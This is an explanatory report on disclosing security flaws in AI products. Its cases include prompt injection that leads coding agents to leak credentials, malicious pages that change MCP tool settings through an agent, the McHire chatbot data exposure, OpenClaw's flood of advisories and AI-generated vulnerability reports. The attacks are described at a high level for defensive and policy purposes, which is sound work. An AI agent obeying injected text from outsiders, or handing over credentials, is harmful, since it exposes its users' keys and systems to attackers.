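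Without a notice, other vendors lose a warning too. Anthropic had confirmed the flaw by November 2025, five months before Guan's post, and a short notice then could have prompted the makers of similar tools to check their own. The problem was common enough to justify one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) recounts that in December 2025 the researcher Ari Marzouk reported more than 30 vulnerabilities in over ten AI coding tools, under the name "IDEsaster". In September 2026 *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported another shared flaw, in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, that let a repository's owner replace a plugin with malicious code even when a team had pinned it as a precaution.

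Deployers also need a public record for their auditors. Suppose Company A uses Anthropic's review tool, and an auditor asks which critical flaws its suppliers reported last year and how quickly Company A dealt with them. An advisory would let the company show the publication date, the affected versions, and the dates it updated and replaced its keys. Without one, it would have no record of the flaw, even if an engineer happened to install the fixed version the day it came out. It also wouldn't know to ask whether the stolen credentials had given anyone access to personal data, which its lawyer needs to know.

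Company A can create part of this record itself by giving the flaw an internal number and saving Guan's post, the vendor's code change and its own list of replaced keys. But it could do this only from April 2026, and only if somebody there read the post.

### The case for saying less

Vendors can reasonably argue for publishing less about such flaws in hosted products, because they can update those products without users doing anything. This argument applies fairly well to Copilot Agent on GitHub's service, but less well to add-ons whose version the user chooses. Even after a vendor fixes a hosted product, users whose keys were stolen still need to replace them.

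Prompt injection is also a general weakness of language models, and a separate CVE for every successful wording would overwhelm defenders with records. Guan partly supports this argument, writing that the injection "is not a bug" because the agent is supposed to read the text. However, one record per product could describe how an outsider can obtain credentials, without listing any wordings. Vendors could also prevent this exposure without solving prompt injection, by keeping credentials out of the environment in which the agent reads strangers' text.

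The most serious argument against publication is that it helps attackers. Thousands of workflows were open to hijacking when Guan published, and attackers can act on a description faster than thousands of teams can change their settings. Those teams are also busy. Schneier (2026) notes that Microsoft's September 2026 update fixed about 972 vulnerabilities, a record, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and many others had signed an open letter warning that the time to patch was shrinking.

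This is a good reason to delay an advisory and to leave out the attack text, but a weak reason never to publish. Anthropic's fix was public on GitHub, so an attacker who followed the project could see which command it had blocked and work out why. Most users don't read code changes, but Anthropic could have warned them in a few sentences that earlier versions can disclose credentials when they process text from outsiders, and that they should update, replace their keys and remove any tool the review doesn't need.

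### When a vendor says the behaviour is intended

GitHub eventually accepted Guan's report, but some disputes end with the vendor still denying that anything is wrong. In one such dispute, the security company OX Security published a report in April 2026 about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic created for connecting agents to tools.

An agent can use a tool that runs on the same computer. To start the tool, the agent's software runs a command from its settings, then exchanges text with the tool through standard input and output (STDIO). The software will run whatever command the settings contain, even one that doesn't start a tool. That is harmless if only the computer's owner can edit the settings. But if a website visitor or an agent that has just read a malicious page can edit them, an outsider can run commands on the machine.

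OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP, because every product built on Anthropic's software kits inherits it. OX suggested that developers list the permitted commands in advance, or that the kits require an explicit "dangerous mode" setting before running arbitrary commands. Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour "expected". According to OX, Anthropic considered STDIO a secure default and left developers to check what reaches it. Anthropic did not object when OX said it would publish.

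TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026) reports that LangChain and Microsoft agreed with Anthropic that the behaviour was intended. It says the vendors mainly argued that a universal standard should be flexible and not restrict what developers can run. The security firm ARMO, quoted in AI Shield Daily (2026), objected that "If STDIO is a vulnerability, so is git clone", because OX's reasoning would also apply to ordinary programming tools such as Git and Docker.

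The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol had written their view into policy. On their disclosure page, they accept reports of flaws in the specification and the official kits, but link to a list of intentional behaviours that they don't count as vulnerabilities. Attacks through STDIO are among the most common entries. Publishing the list is fairer to finders than deciding after a report arrives, but it also lets the maintainers decide disputed cases in advance.

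Whether the command creates a vulnerability depends on who can change it. If only the owner can, an attacker gains nothing, and ARMO's comparison holds. But a product that lets a stranger change the command has a vulnerability, even if the protocol does not. OX found many such products, including LangFlow, which accepted settings from visitors who had not logged in, and the coding tool Windsurf, in which a malicious page could change the settings through the agent. By this test, Anthropic was right that the protocol worked as designed, and OX was right that the design made serious mistakes easy.

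Calling the behaviour intended decides who has to fix it, but doesn't make customers safer. OX made more than 30 separate disclosures. When it published, its list of ten resulting CVE entries showed only three as patched. (The list gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same identifier, so one entry may be wrong.) OX first contacted LangFlow on 11 January 2026, and the maintainers directly acknowledged the report 66 days later. A change to the official kits would have reached many of these products at once.

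It might not have protected them all. The agent-building tool Flowise already allowed only certain commands, but OX got around the restriction through a program on the approved list. A central list could fail in the same way. Approving complete commands, including their options, as OX proposed, would be stronger but less flexible. The "dangerous mode" setting wouldn't block anything, but developers would at least notice the risk when they turned it on.

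OX's headline figures also need caution. It cites 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but automated systems download the same software repeatedly, and an installation is exposed only if an outsider can reach its settings. OX also sells protection against this problem. Its evidence from live systems is stronger. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes the researchers as saying they ran commands on six real companies' services. Those findings can't be dismissed as theoretical, but many disclosure policies would not authorise such a test, and a less careful finder could have damaged customers' data. Fendley and colleagues used private copies, which carried much less risk.

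One of these exclusions covers MCP's own example tools, but outsiders still found flaws there. In the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the project describes the tools as educational examples and says that their repository isn't eligible for vulnerability reports. The Next Web mentions three CVEs in one of the tools, the Git server. Fendley and colleagues also found a hijackable workflow in the repository itself, and received an acknowledgement when they reported it. People had evidently put the examples to real use, so the flaws mattered even though the project had declared the tools out of scope.

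### Telling several vendors at once

When several products share a flaw, the finder usually starts with the organisation whose fix would protect the most people. OX therefore went to Anthropic about the protocol. If that organisation declines or can't help, the finder has to approach each affected product's maker. Each maker may need to tell its customers, and a customer such as Company A may have to tell people whose data it holds.

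The parties often agree to an embargo, a promise that nobody will publish before a set date. This prevents the quickest vendor from exposing the slowest vendor's customers. Each additional participant makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 2% chance of leaking, an embargo fails about 10% of the time with five participants and 45% of the time with 30. Fixes can also reveal the flaw, since anyone can read changes to open-source code before the maintainers announce what they are for.

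An embargo on flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, collapsed in October 2026. According to an account that Willison quotes, there was a leak and an early announcement, and then Calif, one of the security firms that had reported the flaws, mistakenly published a video of a working attack. Calif deleted it, but copies spread and helped other people build attacks sooner. The security company Wiz had found the first flaw on 19 August with the help of commercial AI models, and had confirmed a serious attack by the next day. Attackers can use similar models, so two months of secrecy would have been a risk even without leaks or mistakes.

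An embargo therefore needs a plan for ending early. The parties can write the advisory at the start, decide what would trigger its release (a leak, an attack or a visible fix) and name one person who can publish without waiting for everyone else's approval. Vendors with unfinished fixes can prepare instructions for a temporary workaround, such as switching off a tool.

An outside coordinator such as CERT/CC can do much of this work. It finds contacts at the affected companies, passes the report on and gives the participants a shared place to discuss it. By default, it publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists, though it can adjust the date. Its public note lists each vendor as affected, not affected or unknown. A note on Comment and Control would have given Anthropic's, Google's and GitHub's users one page to consult, and the makers of similar tools a reason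 to respond.

CERT/CC coordinated a case of this kind after the security company Trail of Bits reported a flaw called LeftoverLocals to it in September 2023. The flaw, in graphics processors, let one program read data that another had left in memory, including parts of a language model's answers. CERT/CC worked with seven chip makers, and the parties published the flaw in January 2024 under a single CVE identifier. Chips from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination were vulnerable.

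*Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (August 2024), CERT/CC's review of its own experience, treats AI systems as software to which the ordinary disclosure process still applies. LeftoverLocals supports that view, but it was a conventional memory flaw that engineers could locate and repair. Prompt injection is harder for a coordinator to handle, because each vendor can say that its own product works as designed. Even so, CERT/CC issued a note in 2020 about a weakness with no single owner, warning that attackers could fool machine-learning classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method.

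### When an AI flaw gets a CVE

Under the CVE Program's rules, an organisation authorised to assign identifiers can't refuse one solely because the product uses AI. It still has to decide whether the report describes a vulnerability, and a vendor that assigns identifiers for its own products, as Google and GitHub do, gets to decide first. A finder who disagrees can appeal within the programme, but few will do so after the vendor has accepted the report and paid.

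Prompt injection can qualify for a CVE, since EchoLeak and the Windsurf attack both have one. Comment and Control is the same kind of attack, but the organisations handling the reports treated it differently, so a deployer can't take a missing CVE as evidence that a coding agent is safe.

The programme's counting rules also explain why OX's research produced so many identifiers. A flaw in shared code normally gets one CVE for all the products that contain it. If developers can use a standard safely but several fail to, each affected product gets its own. The separate CVEs for LiteLLM, Windsurf and the others therefore fit Anthropic's view that the mistakes were in the products. They also mean that a company using several MCP products has to follow a separate record for each, and a flawed product won't have a record until somebody tests it.

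## McDonald's hiring chatbot: a data exposure reported without a reporting channel

In June 2025, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry discovered that they could read strangers' job applications to McDonald's, but unlike the finders of EchoLeak and Comment and Control, they did not know where to send their report. The applications were on McHire, a recruitment site that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. Applicants chat with Olivia, a bot from Paradox.ai that collects their contact details, asks which shifts they can work and gives them a personality test. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, the two researchers recount that they spent a few hours on the site after complaints on Reddit about Olivia's nonsensical answers made them curious.

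### A guessable password and a missing check

Carroll and Curry first applied for a job and tried prompt injection on Olivia. This failed, apparently because the bot chose from preset replies. Then they noticed a login link for Paradox staff, entered "123456" as both username and password, and became administrators of a test restaurant. All of its employees worked for Paradox, so the researchers had not yet reached any real applicant's data. If they had reported the password then, a strict triage team might have rejected the report for showing no impact, the reason AI vendors most often give for excluding a flaw.

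They then applied for a job at the test restaurant and saw that the site requested their application by number. The server checked that the user had logged in, but not that the applicant had applied to that user's restaurant, so changing the number brought up a stranger's details. Security specialists call this an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), a common mistake in web applications.

In *Security flaw in McDonald's AI recruitment system exposes data*, Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) calls the password a basic security flaw. A disclosure process that accepted only reports about a model's behaviour would have excluded both weaknesses. Of the things the researchers tried, it would have covered only the prompt injection, which failed. A company that copied OpenAI's safety bounty but not its security bounty would have no channel for a report like this one.

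Applicants have little reason to care which component failed. The OECD's incident monitor lists McHire among AI incidents because the chatbot had collected the data (*McDonald's AI Hiring Bot Exposes Millions of Applicants' Data*, 2025). A disclosure policy can avoid the question of which component failed by defining its scope by results. CodeAI, which runs the teaching site code.org, asks in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* for reports of any "vulnerability, privacy issue, exposed data, or another security issue", which would have covered McHire without mentioning AI.

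Deployers can also exclude such a flaw by limiting their disclosure policies to systems they own. The *Vulnerability Disclosure* policy of Dayforce, which makes personnel software, forbids testing of third-party services that link to its applications. McDonald's India's *McDelivery Bug Bounty Program* covers only the delivery sites and apps that the Indian operator owns. McDonald's could have adopted a policy with either wording and still left out the hiring site that most of its franchisees use.

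### Two sets of figures

The researchers' account and Paradox's statement, *Responsible Security Update* (2025), differ on how much data was at risk.

| | Carroll and Curry | Paradox |
|---|---|---|
| Within reach | Personal data of more than 64 million applicants | One client's chat records, most of them not tied to a candidate |
| Opened | No number given | Seven records, five of them with personal data |
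| Kinds of data | Names, email addresses, phone numbers, addresses, answers to forms, and a token for logging in as the applicant | Names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses; no Social Security numbers |
| Time to fix | Password disabled after 1 hour 45 minutes; full fix confirmed after 28.5 hours | "Within a few hours" |

The figure of 64 million comes from the number on the researchers' own test application, 64,185,742. It is an estimate of how many conversations the system had numbered, and one person may have had several or left before giving a name. If most records held no personal data, as Paradox says, fewer than about 32 million contained any. Five of the seven records the researchers opened did hold personal data, but that is weak evidence against Paradox's claim. Even if exactly half of all records held personal data, a random sample of seven would include five or more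 with personal data 23% of the time, and the researchers did not choose at random.

Nobody outside Paradox can determine how many of the records contained personal details, and the researchers were right not to open thousands of them to try. Even if only one in ten did, that would be millions of records. "Exposed" here means that an outsider could have read the data. SecurityWeek's *McDonald’s Chatbot Recruitment Platform Exposed 64 Million Job Applications* has a corrected headline because no information had leaked online.

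### From the search for a contact to the fix

Carroll and Curry could not find a published contact for security reports at either company. Paradox told customers on its security page, "We worry about security, so you don't have to." The researchers resorted to emailing random people.

The researchers reported the flaws to both companies at 5:46 pm Eastern time on 30 June. McDonald's replied 38 minutes later and asked for technical details. By 7:31 pm the password no longer worked. The researchers asked for an update the following evening, and at 10:18 pm Paradox confirmed it had resolved both issues. This is consistent with Paradox's "few hours", since the company may have finished the repair on the first evening and told the researchers only when they asked. heise online's *Data leak at McDonald's and the AI company Paradox commissioned for recruitment* quotes McDonald's as saying the fix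 came on the day of the report.

This is far faster than the months Microsoft took to fix EchoLeak, but Paradox only had to disable one account and add one check, and engineers have known how to do both for decades. The researchers' log also starts with the report, so it doesn't show how long they spent looking for someone to send it to.

The researchers also took a legal risk, because they had logged in with a guessed password and opened strangers' records, and neither company had offered a safe harbour. Paradox thanked them, but they could not have counted on that. Some other large employers do offer a safe harbour. Walmart's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, rules out legal action and account suspensions.

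### From a security report to a data-protection failure

Carroll and Curry reported two technical faults. Each fault also suggested that someone had failed to protect personal data as the law may require. To find out, the companies had to answer questions that the engineers who fixed the faults could not answer alone.

The five people whose details the researchers saw were in the United States, but the law that applies to the other applicants depends on where they lived. The age of the applications also matters, because many privacy laws require a company to delete data it no longer needs. The researchers believed they could reach every chat that anyone had ever had with McHire while applying. If so, Paradox may still have held the details of people whom McDonald's restaurants had turned down years earlier. The researchers opened too few records to show this, so McDonald's would have had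 to check the dates itself.

Responsibility is harder to assign. Privacy laws commonly distinguish a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*, the consultant Tony Smales identifies McDonald's as the controller and Paradox as the processor. That is a sensible starting point, but franchisees are separate businesses that hire their own staff, so they may be controllers too. Most general US state privacy laws also exempt job applicants' data, though California's is the main exception.

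McDonald's publicly blamed its supplier, Paradox, which accepted the blame. "We own this," said Paradox's chief legal officer, Stephanie King, according to AI Magazine (2025). Such a statement helps with customers, but it doesn't transfer a controller's legal duties to the processor.

The companies then had to find out whether anyone else had read the records. Paradox said it was confident that only the researchers had, because nobody else had logged into the test account since 2019. But the researchers wrote that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have exploited the missing check, so the test account's login history can't rule out access through another account, such as a restaurant manager's. To rule that out, Paradox would need records of which account had opened which application for as long as the check had been missing. It did not say whether it had examined such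 records.

Wholesale copying would be easier to spot in those records than a single lookup. At 100 requests a second, copying 64 million records would take more than seven days and leave 64 million entries in the log. A manager who opened one application would leave one entry, which would look normal unless the investigator compared the manager's restaurant with the applicant's.

Stolen passwords were another possible way in. Krebs on Security (2025) found that malware on a Paradox developer's device had captured hundreds of passwords that June, including some for other large clients' accounts. It also captured a login cookie for Paradox's central sign-on service, set to expire in December. Paradox replied that few of the passwords still worked. Krebs on Security reported no link between the theft and McHire, but the theft is a reason to search the logs for more than one account.

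The companies also had to decide whether to tell the applicants or an authority, possibly within days. Paradox may have emphasized Social Security numbers for this reason, since many US breach laws cover only certain identifiers and would not apply to a name with an email address. European law defines personal data more broadly. Paradox did not say in its statement whether anyone had notified the five applicants or a regulator.

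The report also cast doubt on earlier audits. In February 2019 Paradox announced that it had passed audits for ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, two widely used security standards. Nobody had used the test account since that year when the researchers guessed its password. Paradox told Krebs on Security that it did not hold its contractors to its internal standards at the time of the audits, but that it had since changed this. Its penetration tests, in which hired testers attack the system, also missed the flaw.

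Customers often assume such certificates cover more than they do. An ISO 27001 certificate applies to a company's system for managing security, within a scope the company declares. A SOC 2 Type II auditor checks whether stated controls worked over a period, usually by sampling, and can do this properly yet miss one forgotten account. But both frameworks call for a company to review who has access, and an account that goes unused for six years with the password "123456" is strong evidence that the reviews missed it. McDonald's or any other Paradox customer could reasonably have asked which accounts the audits covered.

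### What a contract could have settled

The public doesn't know what McDonald's and Paradox had agreed. Adam Pilton, a security adviser quoted in Communications of the ACM, says default passwords often go unchanged because the organisation and its vendor each assume the other will change them. Temi Adebambo, head of security at Microsoft Gaming, says consultants set up a product with the default password so that the whole team can use it, and expect the customer to change it at handover. McDonald's may not have known there was a password to change, because the account belonged to Paradox and was outside McDonald's own sign-on system.

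A deployer can deal with most of this before it signs. The time limits below are examples.

| Contract term | Possible wording | What it would have settled for McHire |
|---|---|---|
| Report forwarding | Whoever receives a report passes it to a named person at the other company within four hours, at any time of day | The researchers could have written to either company |
| Response times | The supplier blocks the exposure within a day, and confirms the full repair in writing as soon as it is complete | Nobody would have had to ask the next evening whether the repair was complete |
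| Log access | The supplier records which account opened which person's data, keeps the records for two years and hands them over on request | McDonald's could have checked for itself whether anyone else had read applications |
| Notification | The supplier provides the facts within a day; the deployer decides whom to tell | The five applicants would have had one company responsible for telling them |
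| Supplier accounts | Every three months the supplier lists its own staff's accounts and deletes unused ones | Somebody would probably have deleted the test account in 2019 or 2020 |

Log access is the contract term most worth negotiating. A deployer can usually get a supplier to answer an urgent email without a contract, as McDonald's seems to have done, but no one can recover a log that the supplier never kept. Keeping logs for two years would still have been too short if the check had been missing since 2019. Longer storage also creates a privacy risk, because a log of who opened whose application is itself personal data.

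Franchisees need some of these rights too. If head office signs the contract, a restaurant owner may have no way to demand the logs, even though applicants are likely to ask the restaurant first.

### What changed afterwards

Paradox promised a security contact on its website and a bug bounty. Communications of the ACM later reported that neither had been announced or was under way. By August 2026, Paradox's security page, *We worry about security, so you don't have to*, gave a contact email address and displayed badges for ISO 27001 and SOC 2. It did not mention a bounty, rules for testing or a safe harbour.

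Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, completed its purchase of Paradox on 1 October 2025 and may have inherited the promise (Workday, 2025). In July 2026, Workday listed a "bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure program" in its *Security and Compliance Center*, but didn't specify which it was or whether it covered Olivia. In September 2025, the app directory of Slack, the workplace chat service, had listed Workday as having neither, and gave a customer-support address for security issues. Workday may have started a programme in between, or one of the entries may be wrong. Someone who found a new flaw in Olivia would have an address to write to, but still wouldn't know what testing was allowed.

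News coverage of McHire mentions no lawsuit or regulatory inquiry, but regulators don't announce every inquiry, so there may have been one. The AI Incident Database's *McHire* entry keeps the case on public record, which is useful to employers considering a similar product.

### Reports that never arrive

The companies' speed on 30 June shows that they could act once the right people had the report, but it is little evidence of how often a report reaches those people. Carroll and Curry were experienced researchers, they wrote to two companies at once, and anyone could understand the danger from a sentence containing "123456" and "64 million". An applicant who noticed that Olivia treated some people unfairly would have had more trouble getting a random employee to take an interest.

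Another researcher, who publishes as BobDaHacker, had a much worse experience with McDonald's that summer. Tom's Hardware's *Security researcher driven by free nuggets unearths McDonald's security flaw* describes how BobDaHacker found weaknesses in several of the company's systems. McDonald's had published a security.txt file but removed it two months later. BobDaHacker called headquarters and gave the automated switchboard the names of security staff from LinkedIn until somebody called back. McDonald's then took three months to put a proper login on a site for marketing material, and BobDaHacker found an easy way around it. The company eventually fixed most of the flaws, but according to BobDaHacker it never set up a proper reporting channel.

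Even that story is known only because the researcher kept calling. Suppose ten people find serious flaws at companies without a reporting channel, which more than a third of the vendors in the Edinburgh study lacked. Seven give up, and three reach an engineer who fixes the flaw within a day. The published record will consist of three fast repairs, although seven of the ten flaws are still open. The seven companies won't know about those flaws, and may take the lack of reports as a sign of good security. They could check whether reports get through with little effort, by asking someone outside the company to report a made-up flaw and timing how long it takes to reach an engineer.

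## OpenClaw: an open-source agent with more reports than its maintainers can handle

The maintainers of OpenClaw, a free personal AI agent, received more reports than they could handle, whereas researchers had struggled to find anyone at McDonald's who would read one. Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through messaging apps, and can run commands, edit files, control a browser and use stored passwords. It was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot after a trademark dispute, and has been OpenClaw since 29 January 2026. By late August, about 388,000 people had starred it on GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*.

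### The first serious flaw

The first flaw to attract wide attention was CVE-2026-25253. OpenClaw's control page accepted a server address from a web link and automatically sent the user's access token to that server, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). An attacker who got someone to click such a link could use the token to loosen the agent's restrictions and run commands on the victim's computer. Users who had set OpenClaw to accept connections only from their own machine were also exposed, because their browser made the connection.

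On 1 February, the security company depthfirst published *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys* (2026), which explains that the company's AI system found one weakness while auditing the code and a researcher combined it with another. The fix was already out in version 2026.1.29, which is numbered by date. Hive Pro's *One click to compromise inside OpenClaw's critical RCE flaw* dates the first disclosure to 26 January. If that is right, the fix took about three days, far less than for EchoLeak, but unlike Microsoft's fix it protected only people who installed it.

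### 470 advisories in 75 days

In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) counted the advisories that followed. The weekly rates below come from their totals.

| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 30 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 88 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 38 |

The second wave arrived while the maintainers were still merging patches for the first. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 602 advisories by 15 May. An advisory normally means that someone has confirmed a flaw, so the maintainers probably received many more reports.

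The largest group, 121 of the 470 advisories, concerned the gateway that passes messages between OpenClaw's parts, and 54 of those were rated high or critical in severity. Only 11 advisories concerned the text the model reads, where prompt injection happens. Most of the others were conventional programming mistakes, which do more damage in a program that has its user's passwords and can run commands.

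A few design decisions produced a large share of the reports. OpenClaw tried to recognise forbidden commands from their wording, and researchers kept finding other ways to write the same command. That part of the software accounts for 77 advisories. Another 119 concern the connections to messaging apps, where OpenClaw often identified people by details they could change. Maintainers who fix these flaws one at a time can expect more reports of similar ones.

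Rating reports one at a time can also understate the danger of flaws that work together. Suwansathit and colleagues found three advisories, each rated moderate or high, that together let an outsider take over the computer without logging in. A triage team that left the moderate ones until last would have left part of that route open in the meantime.

There is less evidence on how quickly the project fixed the reported flaws. Zhang and colleagues could not find the code change that fixed the flaw for 130 of the 602 advisories. For comparison, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 53 flaws in tools that agents connect to. Fixes took 37.3 days from the first public report, and unfixed flaws had been public for 92.3 days when data collection ended. Maintainers treated 33 of the 53 flaws as high priority and did not respond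 to three.

### How OpenClaw changed its policy

Suwansathit and colleagues write that OpenClaw lacked a mature disclosure process when it became popular. In a short, undated and apparently early version of its security policy, the project asks for private reports with steps to reproduce the problem, an impact assessment and, "if possible", a minimal demonstration. The policy lists Jamieson O'Reilly as security lead and states that the project has no bounty and no budget for paid reports.

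By version 2026.2.15, in mid-February, the policy required eight items in a report. Several match the fields on Company A's form, but OpenClaw also requires the finder to rate the severity, demonstrate the impact and recommend a fix. These requirements move work from the maintainers to the finder. A security researcher can meet them, but someone who has just noticed their agent sending files to a stranger probably can't.

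The maintainers also had to handle thousands of proposed code changes and other issues. Some contributors had hundreds of proposals open at once, produced by automated systems that searched the project for problems. In GitHub's interview, Steinberger says the team values transcripts of contributors' conversations with their AI agents, and screenshots that prove they tested their changes. The maintainers use AI tools to review AI-written code, and often correct a promising proposal themselves instead of sending it back.

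### Why a patch does not finish the job

*ASTELD* (2026) cites reports that, some months after the first fixes, anyone could reach about 500,000 copies of OpenClaw over the internet, and attackers could take over more than 15,000 of them through known flaws. That is about 3%, but internet scans don't count copies on laptops that accept no outside connections, and CVE-2026-25253 worked against those too.

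Some users don't hear about a fix for weeks. OpenClaw fixed CVE-2026-32897, a flaw that could reveal an access token, in version 2026.2.22, but the CVE record at GCVE dates from 21 March, 27 days after the date in the version number. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) found that GitHub reviewed advisories that came through the US National Vulnerability Database a median of 28 days after the patch, and reviewed those from a project's own GitHub repository much sooner. Until the review, many users get no alert, although attackers can already study the patch.

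Cautious users may also delay updates on purpose. In its *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the University of Toronto advised people to disable automatic downloads from NPM, the service that distributes OpenClaw, and to review each package before applying it. This delays security fixes too, as pinned versions on GitHub do.

Updates don't fix a copy of OpenClaw that its owner has misconfigured. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of problems that OpenClaw users posted on Reddit and GitHub, includes such cases. The project could ship stricter default settings, but users complained when it tightened restrictions on the agent's workspace.

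Attackers have broken into unprotected copies of LangFlow, an agent-building tool that many companies host themselves. They combined two flaws to get in, collected credentials probably meant for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installed cryptocurrency-mining software, and tried to reach other machines. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* gives no dates for LangFlow's fixes, so the case doesn't show how long users had to update. Neither flaw was in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities at the time, so a company that used the catalogue to decide what to patch first would have missed both.

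The same article gives broader figures from the security company VulnCheck. Among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from CVE publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Someone who updates once a quarter may run a vulnerable copy for about 90 days. Attackers never exploit most flaws, but relying on that is risky when an agent has its owner's passwords.

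### Reports made with AI

The best record of how AI has affected vulnerability disclosure comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described a team of seven that received three or four security reports a week and took from hours to several days to assess each one.

Some of the reports were made up. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg examines one that named a nonexistent function and described a crash that never happened. On 1 February 2026, curl ended its bounty and left HackerOne. It has since returned to HackerOne for private vulnerability reports, but its disclosure policy still rules out rewards.

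The invented reports mostly stopped. Ending the bounty probably helped, since nobody could hope to be paid for one, but AI models were also improving quickly. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg calls AI-assisted reports "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy".

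Better reports did not reduce the work. For several days in October, curl received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026. That is about 20 times the rate of a year earlier. Stenberg writes in his slides that good reports take longer to assess because a reviewer can't dismiss them at a glance.

A report can also be accurate without describing a vulnerability. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Anthropic rated one medium and 44 low. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) looked at 34 of the scanner's reports that curl had made public. Curl had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and still had nine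 to assess. Stenberg complains that AI models combine options in ways that no real application would.

The totals for all software show the same growth. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs in 2026 by 9 November, while The Next Web reported 45,207 by 27 July. If the two counts are comparable, the daily rate more than doubled after then, from about 217 to 459. At that rate, the total would pass 100,000 before the end of November.

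Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. VulnCheck emphasizes that the ledger marks only 217 of them as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that this figure is correct but incomplete, because Anthropic counts released fixes separately when the ledger entry has not changed to "fixed". It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that 629 (12%) of the 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers by 2 November had been patched.

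By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, 97 of them patched, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The patched share has since doubled from 6%. But over the next 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23, so the number without a patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of these may never need a patch, since 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check and may include false alarms.

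### A queue that only grows

Suppose a project receives 40 reports a week and can check 25. The backlog grows by 15 a week regardless of the reports' quality, because someone has to check a report to find out whether it is good.

| Weeks since the queue began | Backlog | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 6 weeks |
| 22 | 330 | 13 weeks |
| 52 | 780 | 31 weeks |

After about five months, a finder who allows the customary 90 days will publish before anyone has opened the report. The result is the same as if the project had refused the report or ignored the finder.

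A quick first look at each report can help. If the team has 100 hours a week and a full check takes four, spending ten minutes on each of the week's 40 reports uses nearly seven hours and leaves time for 23 full checks. The queue then stops growing if the team can close the other 17 reports after the first look. But the team may also close some reports of real flaws. If ten of the 40 are real and the team wrongly rejects one in ten of those at first look, it misses one real flaw a week.

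### What the remedies cost newcomers

Each way of reducing the load also affects honest people sending their first report.

| Remedy | How it helps | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Required proof | Removes invented reports | Shuts out people who saw a problem but can't reproduce it |
| Refundable deposit | Makes sending many bad reports expensive | Deters people without spare money and makes anonymous reports difficult |
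| Priority for trusted reporters | Puts reliable reports first | The first report waits longest |
| Limit on open reports per person | Slows mass submissions | Almost none |
| Automated first check | Saves staff time | May reject an unusual report with nobody to appeal to |
| Paid maintainers | Adds hours | None |
| Proposed fix with each report | Saves some repair work | Requires programming skill |

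Requiring proof that a bug exists screens out fewer bad reports than it used to, because such proof is now easy to produce. All 45 of the scanner's claims came with a way to reproduce the problem, and curl still rejected most of those it had assessed by 9 November. OpenClaw's requirement to demonstrate the impact is therefore more useful, although it is also harder for a beginner to meet.

A deposit would punish accurate reporters as well as careless ones. Under curl's rules, a reporter could describe a bug correctly and still lose the deposit because curl decided that the bug endangers nobody. A project that keeps the deposits also earns more when it rejects more reports.

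Some people have already gamed reputation at OpenClaw by copying other contributors' proposals to earn the badges it displayed for accepted contributions. Giving trusted reporters priority can also keep out people the project needs. Vincent Koc, now chief architect at the OpenClaw Foundation, recalls in GitHub's interview that Steinberger ignored him until he turned to security work.

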